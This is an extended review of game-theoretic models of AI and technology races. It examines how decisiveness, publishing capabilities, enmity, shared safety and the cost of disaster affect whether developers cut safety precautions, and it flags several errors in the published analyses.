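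| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 63% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 71% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 79% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 95% | 58% |
| Infinite | 0.48 | 0 | 100% | 52% |

When m is 2, evenly matched rivals with the same enmity would take full precautions, but this laggard already cuts some of its own. Most of the increase in danger comes as m rises from 2 to 10. Above 20, the danger falls a little because the laggard has almost no precautions left to cut and wins less and less often, while the leader can take slightly more precautions.

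### Why risk usually rises with decisiveness

Greater decisiveness makes small leads more valuable, so racers cut their precautions to gain or protect a lead, which raises risk. It also makes the more capable racer more likely to win, which lowers risk because that racer is usually the more careful one. In most cases the first effect is larger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues state the result in Proposition 4. With no information or private information, risk always rises with decisiveness, except where it is zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as it approaches zero. In their simulations with public information, average risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20. The pair in the last table shows how this fall can happen.

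The evidence varies in strength across the three conditions. With no information, the result follows directly from the formula, because F(μ) − F(0) rises with m and safety falls as that difference grows. With private information, the proof in the 2022 draft relies on the formula from Proposition 2, so it does not establish the result for finite values of m. The result is still plausible, since the gains and losses calculated above also show that more racers want to cut safety as m rises.

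*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a separate model and also finds that catastrophe is more likely when the contest is more decisive. Three AI laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable, while safety research stays at 5 percent. The logistic rule again determines who wins, but leads are now measured in months. The base case assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with half of all computing power going to capability research. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance to 49 percent, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81 percent. If speed has no effect on who wins, the chance is 12 percent.

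The base figure is an assumption, so the changes matter more than the levels. The laboratories create danger by moving faster, not by cutting safety research. The model still supports the same general point that racers take more risks when a lead does more to decide who wins. The rise from 75 to 81 percent is small partly because the laboratories reach a cap on the share of computing power they can devote to capability research, which is 95 percent.

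Racers act on what they believe about decisiveness, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that m is fixed and that both sides know it, but they suggest that future models drop both assumptions. They think decisiveness can rise as a technology matures, and they argue that it did during the race for the atomic bomb. A state that considers a race mostly luck might still cut safety if it believes its rival considers the race decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded excitement about rapid, certain progress can increase risk by persuading racers that cutting safety will gain them more than it really would.

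## When publishing capability levels lowers risk and when it raises it

In models of ordinary arms races, better information about a rival's strength tends to make war less likely. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that in races for a new technology, publishing capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. Racers who learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, which lowers the risk, while racers who learn they are close can see that a small cut in safety might win the race.

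Secrecy can also raise risk. A weak racer that cannot see its rival's capabilities knows it is probably behind, so it takes more risks. Emery and colleagues cite a contest model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in which laggards try harder when they know nothing of their rivals' progress than when they know they are behind.

### Small and large gaps

The two effects are easiest to see when the better performer always wins, because the safety rules are then simple and exact. In this example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the values Emery-Xu and colleagues use most often. The leader's capability is 1.3, and its rival's is either 1.2 or 0.3.

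| Rival's capability | What the racers know | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (small gap) | Only their own capability | 0.68 | 0.63 | 32% |
| 1.2 (small gap) | Both capabilities | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.3 (large gap) | Only their own capability | 0.68 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 0.3 (large gap) | Both capabilities | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

When two strong racers are close in capability and each knows only its own level, neither knows that the other is also strong. Each expects to win most races, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster and keeps about two thirds of its precautions.

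If the same two racers publish their capabilities, the leader learns that it is only 0.1 ahead. If the leader set its safety level above 0.11, the laggard could profitably overtake it. The leader therefore drops most of its precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from 32 to 89 percent.

When the gap is large and information is private, the leader behaves as it did before, because it cannot tell a distant rival from a close one. The laggard knows it is weak and takes few precautions. This is harmless against this leader, because the laggard cannot win, but harmful when both teams are weak. If their capabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, the winner's safety level would be only 0.16.

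If two racers are far apart in capability and publish their levels, the leader learns that its rival could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. The leader can then take full precautions without losing the race, which eliminates the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort past races into the same four cases and rate the laggard's risk-taking as low when a large gap is public. Their formula for a race with a certain winner does not quite support this rating. A laggard that knows it is too far behind to win chooses a safety level of 1 − η, which is 0.10 here, slightly less than the 0.16 it chose in secrecy. The race becomes safe because the leader chooses more safety. A real laggard might give up instead, but the model does not let racers leave, an option Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

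### One disclosure and a general rule

With private information, the leader's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + η. With public information, it is the gap between the leader's capability and the laggard's, divided by η. Publication therefore raises the leader's safety level when the laggard's capability is less than 1/(1 + η) of the leader's, provided that the leader is not already at full safety.

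At an enmity of 0.9, that fraction is 53 percent. If the leader has a capability of 1.3, a rival with 0.3 is well below that fraction and a rival with 1.2 is well above it. In the earlier example, South was at 63 percent of North's level, which is why publication raised their risk.

When capabilities are drawn uniformly, the ratio of the lower capability to the higher is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Publication therefore lowers the risk for 53 percent of pairs and raises it for the other 47 percent. At a μ of 1.44 these changes almost exactly cancel, so the average risk is 49 percent with or without publication.

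Requiring every developer to publish its capability level can make some races much safer and others much more dangerous without changing the average risk. A regulator that already knows the capability gap between developers faces a different decision from one writing a rule for unknown future racers. If only large gaps were published, racers would soon learn to infer a close race whenever nothing was published, so withholding small gaps would no longer hide them.

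### The published simulation

To see how this average changes when luck plays a part, Emery-Xu and colleagues plot disaster risk against decisiveness for all three information conditions, again with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9.

When decisiveness is very low, no condition carries any risk, because cutting safety barely improves a racer's chances. As decisiveness rises, private information becomes the most dangerous condition. Once decisiveness (m) passes about 6, public information is more dangerous than private information.

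In the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues, making information public lowers the risk from 36 to 31 percent when m is 4, but raises it from 45 to 47 percent when m is 7. The draft gives the enmity for these figures as 0.2, which must be a misprint for 0.9, since at 0.2 no racer would cut safety at all when m is 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude in their plain-language account that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". They recommend revealing capabilities in less decisive races, especially while the technology is early and uncertain. They also suggest that this result partly explains why leading AI laboratories, as of 2022, published their capabilities and still invested in safety.

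### How safety recovers as decisiveness falls

One explanation for why publishing capability levels can either lower or raise risk starts with a race that the better performer is certain to win, then adds luck. Luck lets the less careful laggard win more often, but it also makes both racers more careful. The point at which publishing switches between lowering and raising risk depends on how quickly this extra care grows when capability levels are published, compared with when they are withheld.

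With public information, most of the danger comes from racers that know they are close. Their temptation to cut safety depends heavily on m, because a small cut greatly raises the chance of winning when a tiny lead decides the race. A racer with private information has to average over every rival it might face, and most of those rivals are not close. The table compares how much each racer's chance of winning rises per unit of safety given up, when everyone starts from full precautions.

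| Decisiveness (m) | A racer that knows its rival is level | An average racer that does not know its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.69 |

When m falls from 20 to 6, the temptation falls by 70 percent for rivals who know they are evenly matched, but barely changes for the average racer in secrecy. Emery and colleagues add that racers with private information never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so weak racers keep taking risks even as luck matters more.

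Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this by fixing one racer's capability at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and varying the other's. When capabilities are public, the race is most dangerous if the second racer is also at 0.5. In that case, neither racer takes any precautions if the better performer is certain to win. At an m of 5 and an enmity of 0.9, each chooses a safety level of 0.44.

In the algebra behind this explanation, the article mislabels m/4 as the rate at which a level racer's chance of winning changes with decisiveness. That rate is zero, because level racers have an even chance at every value of m. The expression m/4 is actually the gain in the chance of winning from a small improvement in performance, as in the middle column of the table. The argument about temptation still works with this reading.

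### The comparison when the better performer always wins

The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give an exact test of the right-hand end of the published curves, where m is infinite. With a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they give:

- private information: 1 − (2 × 1.44)/(3 × 1.9) = 0.495
- public information: 1 − 1.44/2.7 + 0.54³/(2.7 × 1.44²) = 0.495

In a simulation from Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 preprint, public information is more dangerous than private information only over a middle range of m. Its risk rises above that of private information at an m of about 6, peaks at around 20, and then falls until the two risks are equal to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The preprint's graph marks this point.

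The tie is a product of the chosen μ. For μ of at least η + 1, the private-information risk is (η + 1)²/(3μ²), and the public-information risk simplifies to (3ημ − η²)/(3μ²). Public information is therefore riskier when:

μ > [(η + 1)² + η²]/(3η)

The article, the preprint and the draft all print this condition with (η + 1)³ in place of (η + 1)², but one case shows that the square is correct. When μ is 2 and enmity is 0.9, the risk is 30 percent with private information and 38 percent with public information. The squared version matches this result because it puts the threshold for μ at 1.64. The cubed version puts the threshold at 2.84, which would wrongly make private information riskier. The cube looks like an error copied from one version to the next.

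Below η + 1, the condition does not apply and the risk formulas have to be compared directly. Together, the two methods give the value of μ above which publication is riskier in a certain-win race:

| Enmity (η) | Publication is riskier when μ is above about |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |

At an enmity of 1, the two conditions are equally risky for every μ up to 1. At lower enmities, publication is safer below the threshold, even though a tiny lead decides the race. So when a tiny lead decides the race, publication is harmful only if capability varies widely enough compared with what a racer can gain by cutting corners.

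This also means that no single value of m separates safe from dangerous publication. The published crossing at 6 was calculated for one pair of values for μ and η.

### A problem with the private-information curve

The published curve has a more serious weakness at finite values of m. It relies on the formula in Proposition 2, whose proof lets a rival's safety level respond to luck that the rival cannot foresee. In the proof, a lucky rival takes more precautions, which cancels part of its luck. The formula therefore overstates how decisive the race is and how dangerous private information is.

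Solving the game numerically avoids this error. With the usual μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the results are approximately:

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information, published formula | Private information, solved directly | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Solving the game directly reproduces the public-information figures, so they need no correction. Correcting the private-information figures reverses the result when m is 4. In the published curves, making capability levels public lowers the risk from 36 to 31 percent, but in the game as Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, doing so raises the risk from 23 to 31 percent.

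Luck also gives weak racers more reason to keep their precautions, which the explanation based on temptation leaves out. When luck matters, a weak racer sometimes wins, so it has more to lose from a disaster. Safety therefore recovers under private information too. From a certain-win race to one with an m of 7, the risk falls by about 11 points with private information and by only about 2 with public information.

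Decisiveness can still change whether private or public information is riskier, but not always in the direction reported in the published analysis. When μ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk in a certain-win race is 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. When m is 5, solving the model directly gives about 14 percent with private information and 16 percent with public information. In this example, publishing capability levels lowers risk when the race is highly decisive and raises it slightly when it is not.

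Bunched performance makes private information very dangerous in a certain-win race when μ and enmity are low. When m is 5, luck is much larger than the differences in performance, so the bunching hardly matters.

The two opposing effects do not depend on the faulty formula, and the certain-win results confirm that publication can lower or raise average risk. The more specific claim that publication is safer whenever decisiveness is low enough has much weaker support. Emery and colleagues state it as a general finding in the working paper's abstract, but it should not guide disclosure policy until someone has recalculated the private-information curve across a wide range of μ and η.

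### Learning one's own capability

Much of the risk in the last table appears before anyone publishes anything. At m = 4, the risk rises from 0 to 23 percent when racers learn their own capability, and by another 8 points when they also learn their rival's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show more generally, in Proposition 5, that having no information is never riskier than having private information. A racer that knows nothing has an even chance of being the stronger one, so it cannot tell whether cutting safety would help it win or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. It also knows its rival is equally unsure.

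In a certain-win race, a racer with no information takes at least as many precautions as any racer with private information. The racer with no information chooses a safety level of μ/(2η), up to a maximum of 1. With private information, the strongest possible racer chooses μ/(1 + η), with the same maximum, and every weaker racer chooses a lower level. Enmity (η) is never above 1, so 2η is never larger than 1 + η, and the first safety level is at least as high as the second.

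The draft's proof for finite values of m uses the faulty formula to make the same comparison, so it does not settle those cases. But the direct solutions agree with the proposition by a wide margin, with 0 percent against 23 percent when m is 4, and 7 percent against 38 percent when m is 7.

Emery and colleagues also propose that risk is never higher with no information than with public information. They support this with graphs instead of a full proof. The graphs cover enmities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at the usual μ, and values of μ from 0.01 to 25 at an enmity of 0.9, with m running from 0 to 20. In every case shown, no information is at least as safe as public information. Proposition 5 in the published article does not include this comparison.

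### Placing a real race on the scale

Nobody has measured decisiveness in a real technology race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify and suggest looking at how confident scientists and officials sound about the progress they expect. Such statements may show whether decisiveness is rising or falling, but not whether m is 3 or 8.

An m of 6 is higher than it may sound. If two racers are equally capable, and one drops every precaution while the other keeps them all, the careless racer wins 88 percent of the time when m is 2, 98 percent when m is 4, and 99.8 percent when m is 6.

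Rivals who know they are level and have an enmity of 0.9 keep full precautions up to an m of about 2.2. At that point, a racer could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent by dropping every precaution. Racers in the model can therefore stay cautious even when recklessness would give them a large advantage, because a technology built without any precautions is certain to fail and would gain the winner nothing.

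Applying this to a real race requires estimating how much a developer could gain by skipping its safety work, how widely developers' abilities differ, and how much each would lose if a rival succeeded. Few such estimates exist for past races, partly because developers rarely record the precautions they decided not to take. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own, and urge readers to test its assumptions against real races.

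## How rivalry, shared safety and the cost of disaster change the result

Most comparisons between secrecy and publication so far fixed enmity at one high level, counted only the winner's precautions and treated a disaster as no worse than a bitter defeat. Changing any of these assumptions changes how much safety racers give up, and changing some of them also affects whether publication helps.

### Enmity

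Enmity makes each extra win more valuable without changing the cost of a small cut in safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises in all three information conditions, though not equally fast. For two racers, a μ of 1.44 and a race that the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these disaster risks:

| Enmity (η) | No information | Private information | Public information |
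|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 52% | 53% |

With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/η, so it rises fivefold when enmity (η) falls from 1 to 0.2, unless it reaches the maximum first. With private information, the level is x/(1 + η), and the same fall in enmity raises it by only two thirds. In this kind of race, publication therefore helps most when the racers hardly mind losing to each other.

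When luck plays a part, enmity and decisiveness reinforce each other. Evenly matched rivals with public information choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), so doubling either enmity (η) or decisiveness (m) halves it. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated public information with a μ of 0.72 and found that in more decisive races, risk is already high at low levels of enmity. The formulas show the same pattern. When m is 5, no racer cuts safety until enmity passes 0.2, because below that level even a racer that is sure to lose gains nothing from a small cut. When the better performer always wins, risk is already 25 percent at an enmity of 0.2, and it rises to 53 percent at 0.5 and 76 percent at 1.

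Enmity depends on the technology as well as on politics. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states building a new fighter jet to take few safety shortcuts even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would leave them only slightly worse off. They also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between racers lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that is right, revealing a large gap between bitter rivals could be less reassuring than the one-shot model suggests.

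### When the loser's precautions also count

In the basic model, the loser's carelessness does no direct harm. But real races often include several dangerous tests by both sides, and a developer that finishes second may still have a powerful system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a parameter, γ (gamma), for the winner's share of safety. Overall safety becomes γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. They vary γ from 1, which gives the basic model, to 0.5, where both racers' precautions count equally.

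Emery and colleagues suggest that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found an algorithm that gave it a very powerful AI. If progress were gradual, the losers would also have capable systems by the end, and γ would be lower.

A lower γ tempts racers to shirk, because some of the benefit of each racer's precautions goes to its rival. The no-information case shows how much. Each racer wins half the time. When it wins, a share γ of its own safety protects a prize worth 1. When it loses, the remaining share protects a rival's success, worth only 1 − η to it. The racer's loss from a small cut is therefore proportional to γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), while its gain stays the same. Proposition 6 of Emery-Xu and colleagues follows:

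s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if this is larger than 1

When μ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and the winner is certain, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the safety level from 0.80 to 0.44, which raises the disaster risk from 20 to 56 percent. Leaving aside the effect on who wins, a racer that cuts safety bears 91 percent of the pair's combined loss when γ is 1, but only half when γ is 0.5. Luck gives little protection, since the same drop in γ still raises the risk from 1 to 46 percent when m is 5.

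Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with air pollution. They cite Todd Sandler, who noted that since 1985 states had cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions. They attribute the difference to each state keeping a larger share of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

With private information, γ also changes which racers are riskiest. The published solution, Proposition 7, follows the same steps as the faulty Proposition 2, but the game can be solved exactly when the better performer always wins. With the same μ and enmity, the safety levels are:

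| The racer's capability | Safety level when γ = 1 | Safety level when γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.72 (average) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1.44 (strongest) | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The weakest possible racer knows it will lose. When γ is 1, its precautions protect nobody, but when γ is 0.5 they make its rival's success safer, which still has some value to it, so it takes full precautions. The riskiest racers are now about a quarter of the way up the capability range, where they win often enough to be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues place them higher, at "moderately high" capability. Strong racers also become less careful, and the average risk rises from 49 to 61 percent.

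Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the public information case with m at 5 and at 10. In both, the disaster risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5. Over that range, the safety level of evenly matched rivals falls from 0.44 to 0.24 when m is 5, and from 0.22 to 0.12 when m is 10. Overall risk also rises because the loser's precautions have more effect on the risk as γ falls, and the loser is usually the weaker racer, which tends to take fewer precautions.

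Ignorance protects less when safety is shared. In the certain-win race, the average risk rises by 29 percentage points when racers learn their own capability if γ is 1, but by only 5 if γ is 0.5, because at 0.5 uninformed racers shirk too. Emery and colleagues conclude that if losers add to the danger, regulation may have to cover laggards as well as the leader, which would probably require agreement among several states.

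*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the risk when three laboratories race with the risk when a common rule sets the same pace for all of them. It attributes the difference partly to competition for the prize and partly to the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the base case, competition accounts for 65 percent of the difference and the uncounted danger for the rest. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, competition's share falls to 44 percent. Each share is an average over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, and the results differ considerably between the orders.

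### A disaster worse than losing

Racers may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies assign a higher cost to a disaster than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Their Proposition 8 holds that in every information condition, expected safety stays the same or rises as the average cost of a disaster rises. A democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's cuts to safety.

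The basic model never makes a disaster worse than a rival's victory at the highest enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. They ask when two states racing towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work, would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C, where C can be any size. If s is a state's own safety level, r its rival's and P its chance of winning, its average payoff is:

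P[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Their rule for winning is the logistic one, with technological uncertainty σ (sigma) in place of decisiveness, so m is 1/σ. Adding C to this payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes no state's choices, and the result is the payoff used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity equal to W/(1 + C). A worse disaster therefore has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner takes everything and a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, W and C are both 1, and the states behave as if enmity were 0.5.

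Roussel and colleagues give each state only two choices. It can pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. The second figure stands for a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pause does not end the contest in the model, because one of the two states still wins. Depending on the gap between the states and the cost of disaster, the game falls into one of four "worlds":

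- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster.
- In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Their formulas give these ranges for C when the winner takes everything:

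| Gap (Δ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | below 0.7 | none | 0.7 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |

Greater uncertainty (σ) lowers every threshold, so pausing is rational in more cases. At parity, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68 percent when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formula, so σ measures luck. The finding therefore matches the earlier one that risk usually falls as a race becomes less decisive. A smaller winner's advantage (W) also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If W is 0.7 instead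 of 1 and σ is 0.1, level states can sustain one from a C of about 0.8.

These results depend heavily on allowing only two safety levels. If level states could make small cuts, they would keep full precautions only when C was at least 4 with a σ of 0.1, or at least 1.5 with a σ of 0.2. At a C of 2 and a σ of 0.1, they would choose a safety level of 0.6, a 40 percent chance of disaster, whereas the two-choice version allows a stable pause and caps the risk at 15 percent. Trust would also have no role, because Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the version with a full range of safety levels has only one equilibrium without randomising. Roussel and colleagues defend the two choices as closer to how governments decide. That may be true of a public moratorium, but a laboratory can shorten its testing by a week without breaking the moratorium.

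They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether governments' C has passed any of the thresholds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter deployment. In its model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and the first to deploy takes most of the prize. If the system fails, both lose the same amount, D. Each player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. The chance of failure is the same either way, so D does not affect the choice. Raising D only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

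The two results differ because, in the models of Emery-Xu and of Roussel and their colleagues, a racer can make its own victory safer by taking more precautions. In the deployment game, holding back leaves the danger unchanged because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. When the players believe that their safety standards differ, D matters again, but a larger D can make the race worse because a player that considers itself the more careful one gains more from deploying first. A larger disaster therefore deters racers only if they believe that their own caution makes it less likely.

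### The number of firms and their resources

The models so far hold capability fixed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. The technology then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds in its calibrated cases that adding laboratories raises total risk, even where each one slows down.

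Giving every firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Building the technology has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

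Below this same number of firms, extra resources can improve safety because they leave room for safety work alongside development, but above it they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests combining policies that keep the number of competitors low with support for those that remain.

### Assumptions shared by the information models

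Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues base their comparisons of private and public information on several shared assumptions. One is that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Real developers may bunch together because they use similar chips and methods, or a few may be far ahead of everyone else.

In one case, publishing capabilities leaves the average risk unchanged however those capabilities are distributed. This happens when the better performer always wins, enmity is 1 and capabilities span a range of no more than 1. With private information, a racer then chooses a safety level equal to its average lead over the weaker rivals it might face. With public information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its actual lead. The winner's average safety level is therefore the same either way.

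If capabilities span a wider range, some leads are larger than 1, but a leader cannot take more than full precautions. The extra lead in one race therefore cannot offset the risk from a narrow lead in another, and publication raises the average risk when capabilities are evenly spread or follow a wide bell curve. At lower enmity, the shape of the distribution matters more. As long as no leader takes full precautions, publication does best relative to secrecy when a few competitors are far ahead of a closely matched group, and worst when a few trail behind such a group.

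Emery and colleagues' 2022 draft gives two results for other distributions, but both cover only the cases of no information and private information. The reasoning in the proofs also implies the opposite of the stated results, so the results establish little.

The result also depends on the assumption that each added unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, the last precautions probably reduce it more than the first. If performance fell with the square of the safety level, equally capable rivals with an enmity of 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.24 instead of 0.11 when m is 20. When m is 2, they would choose 0.75 instead of 1, because dropping the last precautions would gain them more performance. Revealing a close race would then probably be less harmful when the race is decisive, and more harmful when luck matters a lot. Racers with private information would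 also adjust, so the net effect on the comparison between disclosure and secrecy is uncertain. Emery and colleagues recommend studying other trade-offs, but they do not test how these would affect disclosure.

Assuming that racers cannot leave probably makes publication look worse than it is when gaps are large. In the pair with a gap of 0.48, an m of 6 and an enmity of 1, where the chance of disaster was 53 percent, the laggard's average payoff is only about 0.07. If staying in the race used resources worth more than 7 percent of the prize, the laggard would do better to leave, and the leader could then take full precautions. Some racers that know they are weak would also leave under secrecy, but a fairly strong racer facing a much stronger one would leave only if it could see the gap.

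Publication could also attract newcomers by showing that the goal is within reach. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long so that they can learn from rivals' experiments at no cost. The information models also fix each racer's budget, so a racer cannot spend more after seeing a rival's results. Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that such extra spending might improve safety when few firms compete and reduce it when many do.

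Racers in the models choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead has firms choose their speed at every date. Repeated choices are likely to favour public information because they let a racer reward a rival's restraint.

The last shared assumption is that everyone knows m. Suppose instead that two racers think m is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Evenly matched rivals with public information behave as if m were 6, the average, because a small cut in safety raises each one's chance of winning by m/4 per unit cut. For an average racer with private information and a μ of 1.44, the gain in the chance of winning per unit of safety cut is 0.43 when m is 2 and 0.69 when m is 10. The average, 0.56, is below the 0.68 the same racer would gain if it knew m was 6. Shared doubt about m therefore makes a race with private information safer, but not a close race with public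 information.

Racers may also disagree about m, and publication can change what they believe. A laboratory that publishes steady gains from extra computing power reveals its capability, but it also gives rivals reason to think that resources reliably produce progress. The rivals might then cut safety even if the published gap is large, though neither of the two information models can show by how much.

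## When developers choose what to reveal

In the models so far, racers cannot control what their rivals know. Real developers decide whether to publish a test score, demonstrate a prototype or keep a breakthrough secret, and they usually choose whichever helps them most.

A developer that shows it is ahead may persuade a rival to spend less or give up. But a rival that could still catch up may work harder or cut corners, which is a reason to keep quiet. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists other reasons to disclose, such as showing commitment to the race or publishing an idea first so that nobody else can patent it.

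Much of this research assumes that a developer can prove it has made a breakthrough without explaining how. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) gives the examples of an audited drug trial and a video of a working prototype. A firm has no comparable way to prove that it has not made a breakthrough, so when it stays silent, its rivals cannot be sure whether it has.

### A patent race with two breakthroughs

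In Kocourek's model, two firms compete for a patent, and each needs two breakthroughs to win it. At every moment, each firm chooses its effort, which is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs, and doubling that effort quadruples its cost. A firm's first breakthrough stays secret unless the firm reveals it.

The results depend on how difficult the research is. Kocourek measures difficulty as the cost of effort multiplied by the rate at which firms discount future gains, divided by the value of the patent. When this number is high, each breakthrough is a long-term project.

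If both firms could always see each other's progress, Kocourek's equations would give these efforts at a difficulty of 0.1:

| The firm's own progress | Effort when the rival has no breakthrough | Effort when the rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A firm with no breakthrough works less hard when its rival gets ahead, because it is now less likely to win, but a firm that already has one works much harder when its rival catches up, because either could now win at any moment.

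News of a breakthrough discourages a rival that is behind but motivates one that is level. When progress is secret, a firm that has just made its first breakthrough does not know whether its rival is behind or level. A rival that is behind may also catch up later, and it will then work harder because it knows the race is close.

Another disadvantage of revealing a breakthrough is that the firm never learns whether its rival has caught up. Kocourek proves that once one firm has revealed its success, the other never reveals its own, because doing so would only make the first firm work harder.

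Kocourek calculates numerically when the benefit of discouraging a rival outweighs these costs:

| Difficulty of the research | What a firm does with its first breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.11 | Keeps it secret |
| About 0.11 to 0.17 | Sometimes reveals it early in the race, but never later |
| Above about 0.17 | Reveals it at once, unless the rival has already revealed one |

When research is easy, a leading firm's rival will probably catch up soon, so the leader has little to gain from discouraging it. When research is difficult, the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather wait for the other to reveal its results first.

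Difficulty is hard to observe directly, so Kocourek restates the thresholds in terms of the profit, after research costs, that a firm could expect if it had no competitors and still needed both breakthroughs. If that profit is more than about 35 percent of the patent's value, two competing firms would keep their breakthroughs secret. If it is less than about 26 percent, they would reveal them at once.

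When firms' research costs differ, the firm with lower costs may be the only one to reveal a breakthrough. In one of Kocourek's examples, research costs one firm half as much as it costs the other. The lower-cost firm reveals a breakthrough immediately if it comes early enough, while the higher-cost firm never reveals one.

Firms also do better on average when they can choose what to reveal than when a rule makes all progress public. The differences are small, at most around one percent of a firm's expected payoff. They reflect only the firms' profits, in a race that carries no risk of disaster.

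### Laggards with a shortcut

In Kocourek's model, a laggard can respond to bad news only by changing how much it spends. In the safety models, it can also drop precautions, so a leader that reveals its lead may make the laggard reckless instead of making it give up.

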